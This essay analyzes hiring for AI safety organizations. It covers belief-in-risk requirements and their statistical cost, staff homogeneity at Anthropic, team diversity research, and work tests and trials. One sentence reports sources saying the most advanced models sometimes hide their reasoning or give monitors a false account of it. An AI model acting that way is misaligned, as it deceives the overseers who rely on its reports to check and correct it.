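Multiplying the pool by the share who qualify assumes believers and doubters are equally likely to apply. Suppose 4,000 of the 20,000 researchers meet the requirement and 16,000 don't. If 5 percent of each group would apply, the employer would get 200 believers and 800 doubters, and the requirement would remove 80 percent of its applicants. If 10 percent of believers but only 1 percent of doubters would apply, the employer would get 400 believers and 160 doubters, and the requirement would remove 29 percent.

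Small nonprofits are probably closer to the second case. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes employers that have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries at big technology companies. Few people who think the danger is imaginary would take a pay cut to work on it. A belief requirement rules out few additional candidates for these employers, because low pay has already discouraged most of the people it would reject.

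A company that pays as well as Anthropic attracts many more applicants who doubt AI risk than a lower-paying employer does, so it loses a larger number of able applicants if it rejects people for their beliefs.

The share of believers also depends on where an employer recruits. In Field's survey, respondents rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, although only about ten safety researchers took part. Staff at the leading AI companies may be more worried than the rest of the industry. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from those companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most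 severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more skeptical of explosive progress than researchers at the leading companies.

These interviews can't show what percentage of the hiring pool a belief requirement would exclude, because only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, and ten of those 25 came through personal connections or other participants' recommendations. But the interviews suggest that a company hiring from its direct rivals would lose fewer candidates to the requirement than one hiring from universities.

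### What a smaller pool costs in quality

If an employer loses 80 percent of its applicants, the average skill of the people it hires falls by less than 80 percent. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 50 jobs, and the employer hires those who score highest on a measure of skill. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the top fraction *p* is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by *p*. Here *p* is 0.005 and the height is 0.01446, so the people hired average 2.89 standard deviations above the mean applicant.

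Now suppose the employer first rejects everyone who doesn't meet a belief requirement, leaving 2,000 applicants. If belief is unrelated to skill, *p* rises to 0.025, the height rises to 0.0584, and the average score of those hired falls to 2.34. The requirement has probably removed about 40 of the 50 most skilled applicants, but the employer replaces them with people who are nearly as skilled.

The measure of skill is also imperfect. With a validity coefficient of 0.4, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations in scores becomes 0.22 standard deviations in job performance. The average hire would drop from about the 88th percentile of all applicants to the 83rd.

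The employer might benefit in return if believers fit the organization better. The top fifth of applicants ranked by fit average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean. Studies of employees have found a correlation of 0.15 between fit and performance, so selecting this group would add 0.21 standard deviations of performance, which almost exactly cancels the loss. The balance depends on how strict the requirement is.

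| Share of applicants who pass | Average skill of the 50 hired | Performance lost through lower skill | Performance gained through better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 2.72 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 38% | 2.57 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 2.34 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 13% | 2.17 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3.4% | 1.56 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

On these figures, a lenient requirement slightly improves performance and a very strict one clearly harms it.

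The figures in the last column are probably too high, because belief in AI risk is narrower than the match in values that the 0.15 is based on, and interviewers probably judge fit less well than staff surveys do. With the earlier rough estimate of 0.03 for an interviewer's impression, selecting the top fifth would add only 0.04. The loss would still be 0.22, the same as if the employer rejected 80 percent of applicants at random, because it depends only on how many people the employer rejects.

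The loss from a belief requirement is also larger when the employer measures skill more accurately. If its tests had a validity of 0.2, it would lose only 0.11, because it wouldn't be very good at finding the best people even without the requirement.

Belief and skill may not be independent either. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, believers would be more skilled on average, and the loss would shrink from 0.22 to about 0.12. With a correlation of −0.2, it would grow to about 0.35. Field's survey is slight evidence for a negative correlation, because the most worried experts knew a little less about standard machine learning. But the survey tested familiarity with a few terms, not the ability to do research.

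Performance does not always follow a bell curve. In research, a few people may produce most of the important results. If belief is unrelated to skill, a requirement that only a fifth of applicants meet has an 80 percent chance of excluding the best one. The best remaining applicant may be nearly as good if performance follows a bell curve, but not if the excluded applicant would have made a discovery that no other applicant could.

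An employer that cared only about performance could do better by counting fit as part of each applicant's total score. With validities of 0.4 for skill and 0.15 for fit, it should give fit three-eighths as much weight as skill. The 50 people it hired would then perform about 0.08 standard deviations better than 50 hired on skill alone. A highly skilled applicant who doubted AI risk could still be hired, but a believer would have an advantage over an equally skilled doubter.

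Preventing one employee from hiding a failed safety test could be worth far more than 0.22 standard deviations of ordinary performance. That is a reason to require commitment if the requirement screens out people who would hide such a failure, but belief in AI risk is only loosely related to honesty.

### Plentiful juniors and scarce seniors

The calculation with 10,000 applicants is most realistic for junior jobs. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review, reports that many research fellowships, the usual way into the field, accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. It forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete these programs in 2026.

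Experienced people are much harder to find. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs one of the fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They said their organizations lacked senior researchers who could supervise others, so they hired only the few juniors who needed little supervision. More than ten hiring managers also told BlueDot that they wanted people who could lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. BlueDot recommends its own free course as a way to show that motivation, so it has some interest in reporting that employers look for it.

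Some of the scarcest people combine several unusual qualities. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) lists chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the AI field. If 30 people in the world had the policy experience and Mandarin a job required, and a fifth of them met a belief requirement, six would remain. If a third of those six were willing to apply, the employer would have two candidates.

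Several of the leaders Barnes surveyed thought that a short course or fellowship could teach a talented person enough about AI for most jobs outside technical research. Requiring belief may therefore exclude people permanently, while requiring only this knowledge excludes them for the few weeks or months they need to learn it.

According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers who want senior operations staff mostly find "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors". A belief requirement therefore limits senior hiring much more than junior hiring. Juniors usually come through fellowships and student groups that attract people who already worry about AI, whereas experienced managers and engineers usually come from industries where few people do. The table compares two cases, using invented applicant numbers and shares of believers. The skill scores are relative to each group's average.

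| | Fellowship | Senior research job |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 2,000 | 10 |
| Places | 60 | 1 |
| Share who meet the requirement | 80% | 20% |
| Applicants left | 1,600 | 2 |
| Average skill of those chosen without the requirement | 2.27 | 1.54 |
| Average skill of those chosen with it | 2.18 | 0.56 |
| Performance lost | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Most of the difference comes from the share of candidates who believe. If eight of the ten senior candidates met the requirement, the loss would be only about 0.05. But a small pool is more likely than a large one to contain no one who meets the requirement. If each of the ten candidates has a 20 percent chance of meeting it, there is an 11 percent chance that none will. With five candidates, the chance is 33 percent.

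An unfilled senior job also holds back other people's work. If a senior researcher would have supervised four juniors, leaving her job open for six months could mean losing up to two years of their work as well as half a year of hers. A count of the experienced professionals whom safety employers turn away may therefore understate how much they matter.

Some employers have considered this trade-off and still prefer candidates who share their beliefs. A grantmaker quoted in the review said that experienced people from outside the community don't always work out, and that it is usually better to hire someone young who shares the organization's values and let them learn. The review estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, so each of them has a lot of influence over which projects get money. But this grantmaker had also started young, and may have favored that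 route for that reason.

Belief also matters most in many of the jobs where requiring it makes hiring hardest, because senior researchers often decide which dangers their teams will study. MATS Research found that employers expect that within two to five years, as AI takes over more technical work, they will need fewer juniors to do it and will put more value on the judgment to choose good research directions. If these employers are right, they will face this dilemma in more of their hiring.

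AI safety organizations can avoid shrinking the pool for some senior jobs. Research managers help other people plan and finish projects, often without choosing the team's overall direction, and the review found them particularly hard to hire. A skeptic who had run a laboratory for fifteen years could supervise several of the juniors these organizations now turn away, while someone who believed in AI risk decided what they worked on.

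## Does screening make an organization think alike?

Requiring applicants to believe in AI risk affects the mix of opinions on staff as well as the size of the hiring pool. If everyone at a company thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, they may all misread the same test result or neglect the same evidence. This worries people who would rather select for good reasoning. But colleagues also come to agree by working together, so employees who think alike now may not have done so when they were hired.

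### Attraction, selection and attrition

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed that organizations become more uniform through a repeating cycle. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarizes the cycle: an organization attracts people who resemble its staff, selects similar people from those who apply, and loses the ones who don't fit. Founders start the cycle, because their goals determine what kind of organization it is and whom it attracts.

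No single step has to be strong to make an organization think alike. The table uses invented rates. Half of the people who could do a job believe in AI risk, and believers are twice as likely as doubters to apply. The interview passes 70 percent of believers and 30 percent of doubters. Each year, 10 percent of the believers and 20 percent of the doubters leave.

| Group | Share who believe | Chance that two random members disagree |
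|---|---|---|
| People able to do the job | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants | 67% | 44% |
| New hires | 82% | 29% |
| The same hires after three years | 87% | 23% |

If the employer ignored belief and passed believers and nonbelievers at the same rate, believers would still make up 74 percent of the staff after three years. So an organization can become quite uniform without screening for belief, and dropping a belief requirement would restore only some of the variety.

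Schneider thought similarity could help a young organization coordinate but would later make it ingrown and slow to change. He and others have tested the first part of the theory, that organizations become uniform, mostly by measuring personality. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organizations and found that managers in the same organization had more similar personalities than chance would produce. But the similarity may have been slight, because with a sample that large, a standard test would usually detect an effect even if differences between organizations accounted for only half a percent of the variation in a trait.

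Studies of the separate steps have had mixed results. For attraction, *Do People Make the Place?* had people choose between job offers from two organizations. The groups choosing each organization differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. Selection has better support. Kristof-Brown and colleagues found that recruiters' impressions of fit are closely related to who gets an offer. Interviewers would strengthen this step if they judged arguments by whether they liked the conclusions.

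Some evidence also supports attrition. In *Some Differences Make a Difference* (1991), the psychologist Susan Jackson and her colleagues followed the top management teams of 93 bank holding companies for four years. They looked at differences in age, education, career experience and military service. Teams with more of these differences had higher turnover, and the members who differed most from their colleagues were more likely to leave. Denton (1999) found in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality* that personality varied less among employees who had been with an organization longer.

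Some of the similarity within an organization comes from its mix of occupations. Schaubroeck, Ganster and Jones (*Organization and Occupation Influences in the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Process*, 1998) studied 681 people at five organizations and found that the link between personality and wanting to leave depended on a person's occupation as well as their employer. An AI company could look uniform because it employs hundreds of machine learning engineers, who may resemble machine learning engineers elsewhere.

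This research is only a rough guide to beliefs about AI. Adults' personalities change slowly, so if long-serving staff have similar personalities, the most likely reason is that people with different personalities left or never joined. Opinions about AI can change in a month, so long-serving staff who share them may have persuaded each other.

### How "fit" came to mean shared pastimes

Employers that select for fit may make their staff more alike in other ways without narrowing the range of opinions. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 professionals who hired for elite investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, and observed a hiring committee at work. More than half of these professionals ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage.

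The interviewers in Rivera's study largely used "fit" to mean that an applicant had similar hobbies, experiences and ways of presenting themselves. Some asked themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck with the applicant at a snowbound airport. An interviewer who rowed in college could warm to another rower and sincerely report that the applicant would do well at the firm. Rivera reports that concerns about fit often outweighed concerns about productivity alone. The interviewers did expect applicants to have the basic skills, and the study didn't follow the people they hired, so it doesn't show how much performance the firms gave up.

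The firms gave interviewers a lot of freedom to decide what fit meant. Daniela Amodei had this danger in mind when she advised companies to write down the qualities they want. A written list helps, but interviewers still have to decide whether a candidate's story shows integrity, and they may find the story more convincing from someone who talks like them.

An AI safety employer that tracks only its staff's nationalities, or only their opinions about AI risk, could miss ways in which they think alike. People from ten countries might all put the risk at 20 percent and never ask whether the danger is real. People who disagree about the size of the risk might still have gone to the same few universities and read the same blogs, and so overlook how a model could harm people unlike themselves.

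### Shared beliefs at Anthropic

Journalists have often described Anthropic's staff as unusually like-minded. In *The Cult of Anthropic*, Palazzolo calls them perhaps the most ideologically devoted employees at any model developer and says some researchers describe them as "cultish". An Anthropic hiring manager made the same comparison in a joking text. The Washington Post article excerpted on Slashdot, which draws on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company, describes staff who share views on AI and China and a conviction that Anthropic and Dario Amodei know what is best for the world. A former employee who left in 2026 said people there reasoned that because they were "the responsible ones", gaining more power was the responsible thing to do.

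A shared belief that their company is the responsible one could be more dangerous than agreement about the size of the risk, because it gives employees less reason to ask whether outsiders should check the company's work. Two colleagues who both put the risk at 20 percent can still argue about whether a particular model is safe to release.

But a dozen people can't represent a staff of thousands, and reporters have reason to choose the most striking descriptions. Other accounts are more mixed. According to Z Finance, some employees who had expected a company of effective altruists were surprised to find ambitious, accomplished researchers there, not just armchair philosophers. This fits what Vendrov's teammate said at the lunch, that some of them just wanted to build cool things.

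Vendrov's memoir also shows how a company can look more uniform than it is. By November 2022, the company's main approach to making AI safe didn't make sense to him. But his colleagues were brilliant and the leaders responded well to criticism, so he told himself to be more open-minded and suppressed his doubts. A month later he still had them, but he couldn't win any of the arguments. A colleague might well have thought he supported the strategy. He has since left, so the company lost a doubter who had passed its interviews.

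Anthropic also surveyed 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults about AI's future in August 2026, asking both groups mostly the same questions, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The table combines figures from that summary and from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). The second and third rows compare staff with US workers, and the last compares staff with US adults who use AI at work.

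| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% | Over 50% |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% | 59% |

On the question about a Nobel-level discovery, two randomly chosen employees would disagree about 16 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for two members of the public. That is a large difference, but the question is about how capable AI will become. An employee could expect AI to cure cancer by 2030 and still consider a catastrophe very unlikely.

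### Selection or experience

Anthropic's interviews probably can't account for most of the gap between its staff, 91 percent of whom expect a Nobel-level discovery, and the public, 39 percent of whom do. An interview that passed 70 percent of people with that expectation and 30 percent of the rest would raise the share from 39 to only 60 percent. To reach 91 percent, it would have to pass people with that expectation at about 16 times the rate of the rest, rather than 2.3 times.

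Attraction could explain much of the remaining gap, since people who think AI is about to transform science are more likely to apply to an AI company. Engineers at an AI developer that doesn't ask about values would be a better comparison than the general public, because they have similar training and also chose to work on AI.

The employees may also know more about AI, since many of them use it all day and some have worked with models the company hasn't released. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this relationship was much the same in both groups. According to the Korean summary, the researchers concluded that the groups differed in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labor market. But this doesn't rule out selection either, because a company that hires enthusiasts will have employees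 who use AI more.

The staff may have been right. Three months after the survey, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an unreleased version of Claude. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but this famous problem had been open for more than 150 years. Uniform opinion is a problem when the shared opinion is wrong, and in August the public may have been further from the truth than the staff.

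Employees can also pick up opinions from Amodei's regular talks. According to Fortune, he has said his candor keeps everyone on the same page, though he meant that they should all know the company's problems.

Attrition has had little time to shape opinion at Anthropic. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee had been there for about nine months. Most of the staff therefore either arrived with their current opinions or acquired them quickly.

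The lunch, the Post's interviews and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because all three describe people who already worked at Anthropic. The company could learn more by surveying employees in their first week and again a year later. If 85 percent of new hires already expected a Nobel-level discovery, most of the agreement would come from who applied and who was hired. If only half did, most of it would have developed on the job, although the company would still have to find out whether the evidence or their colleagues had persuaded these employees.

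### Shared fear and disputed strategy

Screening has not made Anthropic's employees think alike about everything, since they disagree about whether to release its strongest models. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer think their company can safely release its most powerful models. Some believe researchers can fix the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

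Employees with direct knowledge of the dangers told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is evidence against the idea that the workforce thinks its leaders know best. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company.

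Mills doesn't report how many employees take each side, and the sources may be unusually worried. The positions in the article all start from the premise that the models are dangerous. Screening out doubters would explain this, but OpenAI has the same dispute even though it reportedly makes less use of explicit values tests. The shared alarm more likely comes from what people at both companies have seen. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a false account of it.

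People outside the companies who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about strategy too. Nolan reports that the protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock listing wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI, whereas the company says that building AI carefully and succeeding commercially pushes its competitors to be safer. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic is really racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans to pause there to do safety research before going further. CA23 thinks the plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic is unlikely to have more than a month's lead over its competitors to use for a pause. But CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

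Employees hired under a belief requirement can therefore still disagree about a lot. The requirement excludes people who think the danger is imaginary, but not people who think the company is making it worse. If the employer also screened for support of its strategy, it would lose the second group too. Those people may be the more useful critics for a company that already takes the risk seriously, because they know its reasoning well enough to find specific mistakes.

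### When differences help a team

Asking many people for their opinion is less useful when they think alike. If people's estimates are equally inaccurate and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* estimates is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. The table gives this equivalent number of independent estimates for two groups.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 1,000 people |
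|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If employees' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined judgment of a thousand employees is only about as accurate as that of two independent ones. Hiring more people with the same blind spots hardly improves accuracy, but adding one outsider who makes different mistakes could improve it a lot.

Real teams, however, often fail to use what only some of their members know. For example, five team members might all know the same two reasons to release a model, while each also knows a reason not to that the others don't. Such teams tend to discuss the reasons they share and release the model. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod pooled 65 experiments of this kind in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when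 each member had only part of the information than when every member had all of it.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that groups made better decisions when members started out preferring different options, even if none of them preferred the right one. Their disagreement led them to discuss the evidence more thoroughly. Someone who doubts AI risk could therefore improve a safety team's decisions even if she is wrong about the risk.

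Outside the laboratory, the benefits are smaller. Ute Hülsheger, Neil Anderson and Jesus Salgado combined 104 studies in *Team-Level Predictors of Innovation at Work* (2009). Innovation had a correlation of about 0.16 with differences in job-related knowledge and skills, about −0.13 with differences in background such as age or ethnicity, and 0.49 with shared commitment to clear goals. The last figure is probably too high, because team members in many studies rated their own innovation, but the results suggest that shared purpose and varied expertise can both be useful.

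Those studies measured what people knew, not whether they disagreed. The closest evidence on opinions comes from research on task conflict, or disagreement about the work itself. In 2003, Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart estimated its correlation with team performance at −0.23. *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), a larger meta-analysis of 116 studies by Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn, put the correlation near zero. It was more positive in top management teams, when performance meant decision quality, and where disagreements about the work seldom became personal.

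*When Member Homogeneity Is Needed in Work Teams* (2000), in which Clint Bowers, James Pharmer and Eduardo Salas combined 13 studies, found that teams of similar people did better on easy tasks and mixed teams did better on hard ones. The studies looked at differences in gender, ability and personality, so the finding may not extend to opinions. If it does, an AI company could have like-minded people restart crashed servers or run a fixed set of tests, but would want more variety in the group that decides which dangers to test for.

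*Why Differences Make a Difference* (1999), by Karen Jehn, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, comes closest to separating purpose from opinion. It studied 92 work groups at a household moving company and distinguished differences in knowledge from differences over the group's goal or mission. Groups with more varied knowledge performed better, especially when members agreed about the mission. Members of groups that disagreed about the mission were less satisfied and less inclined to stay.

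An AI safety team's mission might be to prevent serious harm from AI. A statistician who puts the risk of catastrophe well below one percent could share that mission with a colleague who puts the risk at 30 percent. They would probably disagree about which tests to run first, and the team would learn from the argument. They would have more trouble working together if one of them thought the tests existed only to reassure customers.

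## Do paid work tests and trial periods work better?

An employer could pay a statistician who is skeptical about AI risk to do some of the job before deciding whether to hire her, and see how she works with a colleague who is worried about it. In a work test, applicants do a sample of the job, usually for a few hours, and the employer scores the result. In a trial period, they do the job itself for weeks or months before the employer decides on a permanent offer. Both methods cost more than an hour-long interview. Work tests predict performance much better than unstructured interviews do, but no better than structured ones.

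### Building and scoring a work test

In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes spending two weeks building a test for engineers who make Anthropic's software run faster. Applicants had four hours to speed up a slow program for a simulated computer chip. They were scored on the number of clock cycles the finished program took, which left little room for a grader's taste. Hume avoided tasks that depend on a single insight, because an applicant who missed it would have no other chance to show skill. The test required no knowledge of machine learning, which good engineers could learn on the job.

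Most jobs don't produce a number like that, so graders need a scoring guide. Suppose a funder gives applicants six hours to decide whether it should support a small research group. The guide might award points for finding the shakiest assumption in the proposal or noticing that the budget doesn't add up. If someone removes the names before the answers are read, graders can't favor a friend or a famous university, and they can't see that an applicant called AI catastrophe far-fetched on the application form. This protects doubters better than an interview can, as long as the task doesn't require an opinion about AI risk.

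Employers can try out a test before they rely on it. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, was considering a new late-stage test for researchers. Cohen's *Help GiveWell test a new research work trial* offered volunteers $461 for five hours on it, or about $92 an hour.

Someone in a trial period leaves at the end unless the employer makes an offer, whereas an employee on ordinary probation keeps the job unless the employer ends it. Forethought, for example, hires researchers with a three-month probation. Most managers dislike dismissing someone who moved cities to join them. A trial therefore lets an employer take on people it wouldn't yet hire, and expect to turn many of them away.

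### How well each method predicts performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a widely used summary of how well hiring methods predict overall job performance. Paul Sackett and three colleagues revised it in 2022. The table takes both sets of validity coefficients from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). "Work sample" is psychologists' term for a work test. About one workplace in ten would have a validity below the figure in the fourth column. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example about fit, that half of all applicants would be good hires and that the employer hires the half who score best.

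| Method | 1998 | 2022 | One in ten falls below | Good hires out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 60 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56 |

The validity of structured interviews varies widely between workplaces, probably in part because some employers design them better than others. Work samples have a lower average validity but vary only about half as much, so an employer that doubts its interviewers might still prefer a test. It could also use both. If their scores had a correlation of 0.3, which is a guess, the best combination would have a validity of about 0.47.

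The 1998 figures were higher partly because newer studies have found weaker results and partly because of a statistical correction for range restriction. As with fit, employees' scores often vary less than applicants' scores, especially if the employer hired them on similar tests, and this weakens the correlation. If *r* is the correlation among employees, and applicants' scores are *U* times as spread out, a standard formula for the correlation among applicants is *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)). A correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43 with a *U* of 1.5, but only 0.33 with a *U* of 1.1.

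To calculate *U*, researchers need applicants' scores, which they usually have only from studies that tested applicants and later measured the new hires' performance. About 80 percent of studies tested people who already had the job. Earlier analysts applied the average correction from the applicant studies to all the others too. Sackett and colleagues argue that this inflated the results, because employers had almost never used the test in question to hire those employees, so their scores should be nearly as spread out as applicants' scores. They left out the correction wherever they had no sound basis for it.

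Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, reply that nobody has shown that studies of current employees suffer less from range restriction, and they cite large reviews from the 1980s that found about the same amount in both kinds of study. They add that employees' scores on cognitive ability tests are typically about 70 percent as spread out as applicants' scores. By the formula above, that would raise the validity of those tests from 0.31 to about 0.42. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett's team answered a related critique. They accepted that severe range restriction can occur but argued that the conditions for it are uncommon. The size of the correction is still disputed. According to *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, Sackett's approach would raise a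 raw correlation by up to 30 percent, while critics would raise it by 30 to more than 70 percent.

The dispute matters more for cognitive ability tests than for the choice between a work test and an interview. Work samples and structured interviews had almost the same validity in the 1998 figures, and work samples are slightly behind in the current ones. An employer has little reason, on either set of figures, to expect a work test to do much better than a well-planned interview. Newer evidence has also weakened the case for cognitive tests. Sackett and colleagues cite an analysis of 113 studies from this century that puts the tests' validity at 0.23, even after a correction for range restriction.

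Evidence on trial periods is much more limited. Schmidt and Hunter's summary gave job tryouts a validity of 0.44, but the revised table has no figure for them.

### Open Philanthropy's 2018 hiring round

Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes how Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, hired research analysts using a résumé screen, three paid remote work tests, an interview, and a three-month in-person trial. The jobs weren't specifically about AI. Nearly everyone in the trial assessed the likely impact of the organization's farm animal welfare program, along with at least one project closer to their own specialty. But AI safety grantmakers also have to judge what a grant is likely to achieve.

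| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | Many hundreds |
| Had very strong résumés and seemed aligned with the mission | More than 100 |
| Did best on the work tests | 58 |
| Received an invitation to the trial | 17 |
| Took part in the trial | 12 |
| Got the job after the trial | 4 |
| Got the job on their test results, without a trial | 1 |

Trial participants received a salary, health insurance and help with housing and moving, and those who got no offer received three months of severance pay. If all eight people who weren't hired received severance, Open Philanthropy paid for 36 months of trial work and 24 months of severance to hire four people, or 15 months of pay per hire.

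Muehlhauser's main lesson was that good applicants were plentiful but the organization was bad at telling which of them could do the work right away. In most cases, the hiring committee didn't feel it had a good idea of who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that it could get one much sooner than four to six weeks. This suggests that months of shared work reveal things that tests and interviews miss. But Muehlhauser also blamed the job itself. The organization had never done much of the work before, so it couldn't show people a finished example or tell them clearly how it would judge them.

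The work tests had problems too. Open Philanthropy borrowed some from GiveWell, which had refined them over several years, and wrote a new one that simulated the evaluation of a grant. The borrowed tests seemed fairer and more reliable but were less relevant to the job. The new one was more relevant but may have given an undue advantage to people who already knew certain ideas. Graders scored the tests blind, but that couldn't hide a candidate's familiarity with those ideas, so a skilled outsider could lose points for lacking context even if nobody asked what she believed.

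Blind scoring couldn't broaden the applicant pool either. Of the 58 people who did best on the tests, 90 percent had heard about the job from several sources in the organization's networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Muehlhauser thought that roughly a quarter of them might not have applied without personal encouragement.

Open Philanthropy decided not to repeat a trial on this scale soon, partly because participants had found it more stressful than expected. It planned to try out far fewer people each year and tailor each trial to the person. The round can't show how accurate the trial was, because nobody knows how the eight people who left would have performed. It does show that the organization wasn't short of applicants who shared its purpose, since more than 100 seemed to.

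### Two-day trials and four-month fellowships

METR, the nonprofit that measures AI systems' abilities, now uses much shorter trials. Its general call for applicants, first posted in January 2023, described one to three work tests, paid if they were likely to take more than an hour, and ideally a trial of one to four weeks. According to METR's *Careers* page, in-person trials now typically last about two days, and the process also includes behavioral interviews. According to the job posting *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, METR evaluates candidates primarily through work tests and can be flexible about the trial.

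Two days is long enough to see how someone debugs a program and takes criticism, but if Open Philanthropy's experience is typical, it's far too short to learn how they work once the job is no longer new. METR may have a clearer idea than Open Philanthropy of what it is looking for, though.

Research fellowships have partly replaced long trials. Fellows in Anthropic's program work full-time for four months on a safety project with a mentor from the company. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 35 percent of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company. Many others took safety jobs elsewhere. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* reports that over 80 percent of another fellowship's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety.

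These figures show that employers like to hire former fellows, but not whether fellowships identify the right people to hire. Unlike most trials, though, a fellowship can give people who don't get an offer published work to show other employers. Over 65 percent of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the program.

A fellowship can still screen for mission alignment, however. In a posting for its mid-2026 cohorts, Anthropic told applicants they might be a good fit if they "are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". Someone who doubts these risks and took this literally wouldn't apply, so she would have no chance to change anyone's mind about hiring her through four months of excellent work.

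### What work reveals about motive

Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which people reach when they try their hardest, from typical performance over a long period. In their example, soldiers repair a radio while an observer checks off each step. Most soldiers will do their best for that long, whether or not they are usually careful. A work test likewise shows what an applicant can do at her best, but almost nothing about whether she would work as hard on dull tasks in her second year.

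Longer trials give a closer picture of how someone typically works. Suppose a mentor asks a fellow to try 40 variations of a safety test on a model, and the first 25 all give the same result. The fellow could skip the other 15 and report that they looked similar, but the mentor can find out if she reads the logs a month later. An applicant can rehearse a story about being careful, and interviewers rarely notice, but faking 15 tedious test runs is harder than doing them.

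People in a trial still have strong reasons to behave well. If the job comes with millions of dollars in stock, someone who doesn't care about the mission may be careful for four months and then relax. Trials are probably better at exposing carelessness, which people find hard to suppress for that long, than a plan to leave as soon as the stock vests.

Candor is harder to judge, because a trial can discourage it. A fellow who thinks his mentor's project is misconceived may keep quiet if the mentor will help decide whether he gets a job. An employer that reads his silence as agreement could hire the most compliant people and lose those who would have objected to a bad decision. The employer could ask each fellow to write a criticism of the project and have someone other than the mentor judge it.

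Paid work tests and trial periods reveal little about a candidate's beliefs. A good engineer can spend four months improving an AI monitor without anyone learning whether she thinks AI could cause human extinction. That is an advantage for employers who hire on skill, but employers who require belief in AI risk would still have to ask candidates about it.

### Hours, families and visas

Applicants can spend a lot of time on tests for jobs they don't get. If 400 people spend two hours each on a first test, and 100 of them spend another 12 hours each on a second, they spend 2,000 hours in total, about a year of full-time work. If each test takes an hour to grade, staff spend another 500 hours. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* thinks applicants might together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. Constellation's *Talent Fellows / Contractors* advertises for people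 to help review more than 10,000 applications.

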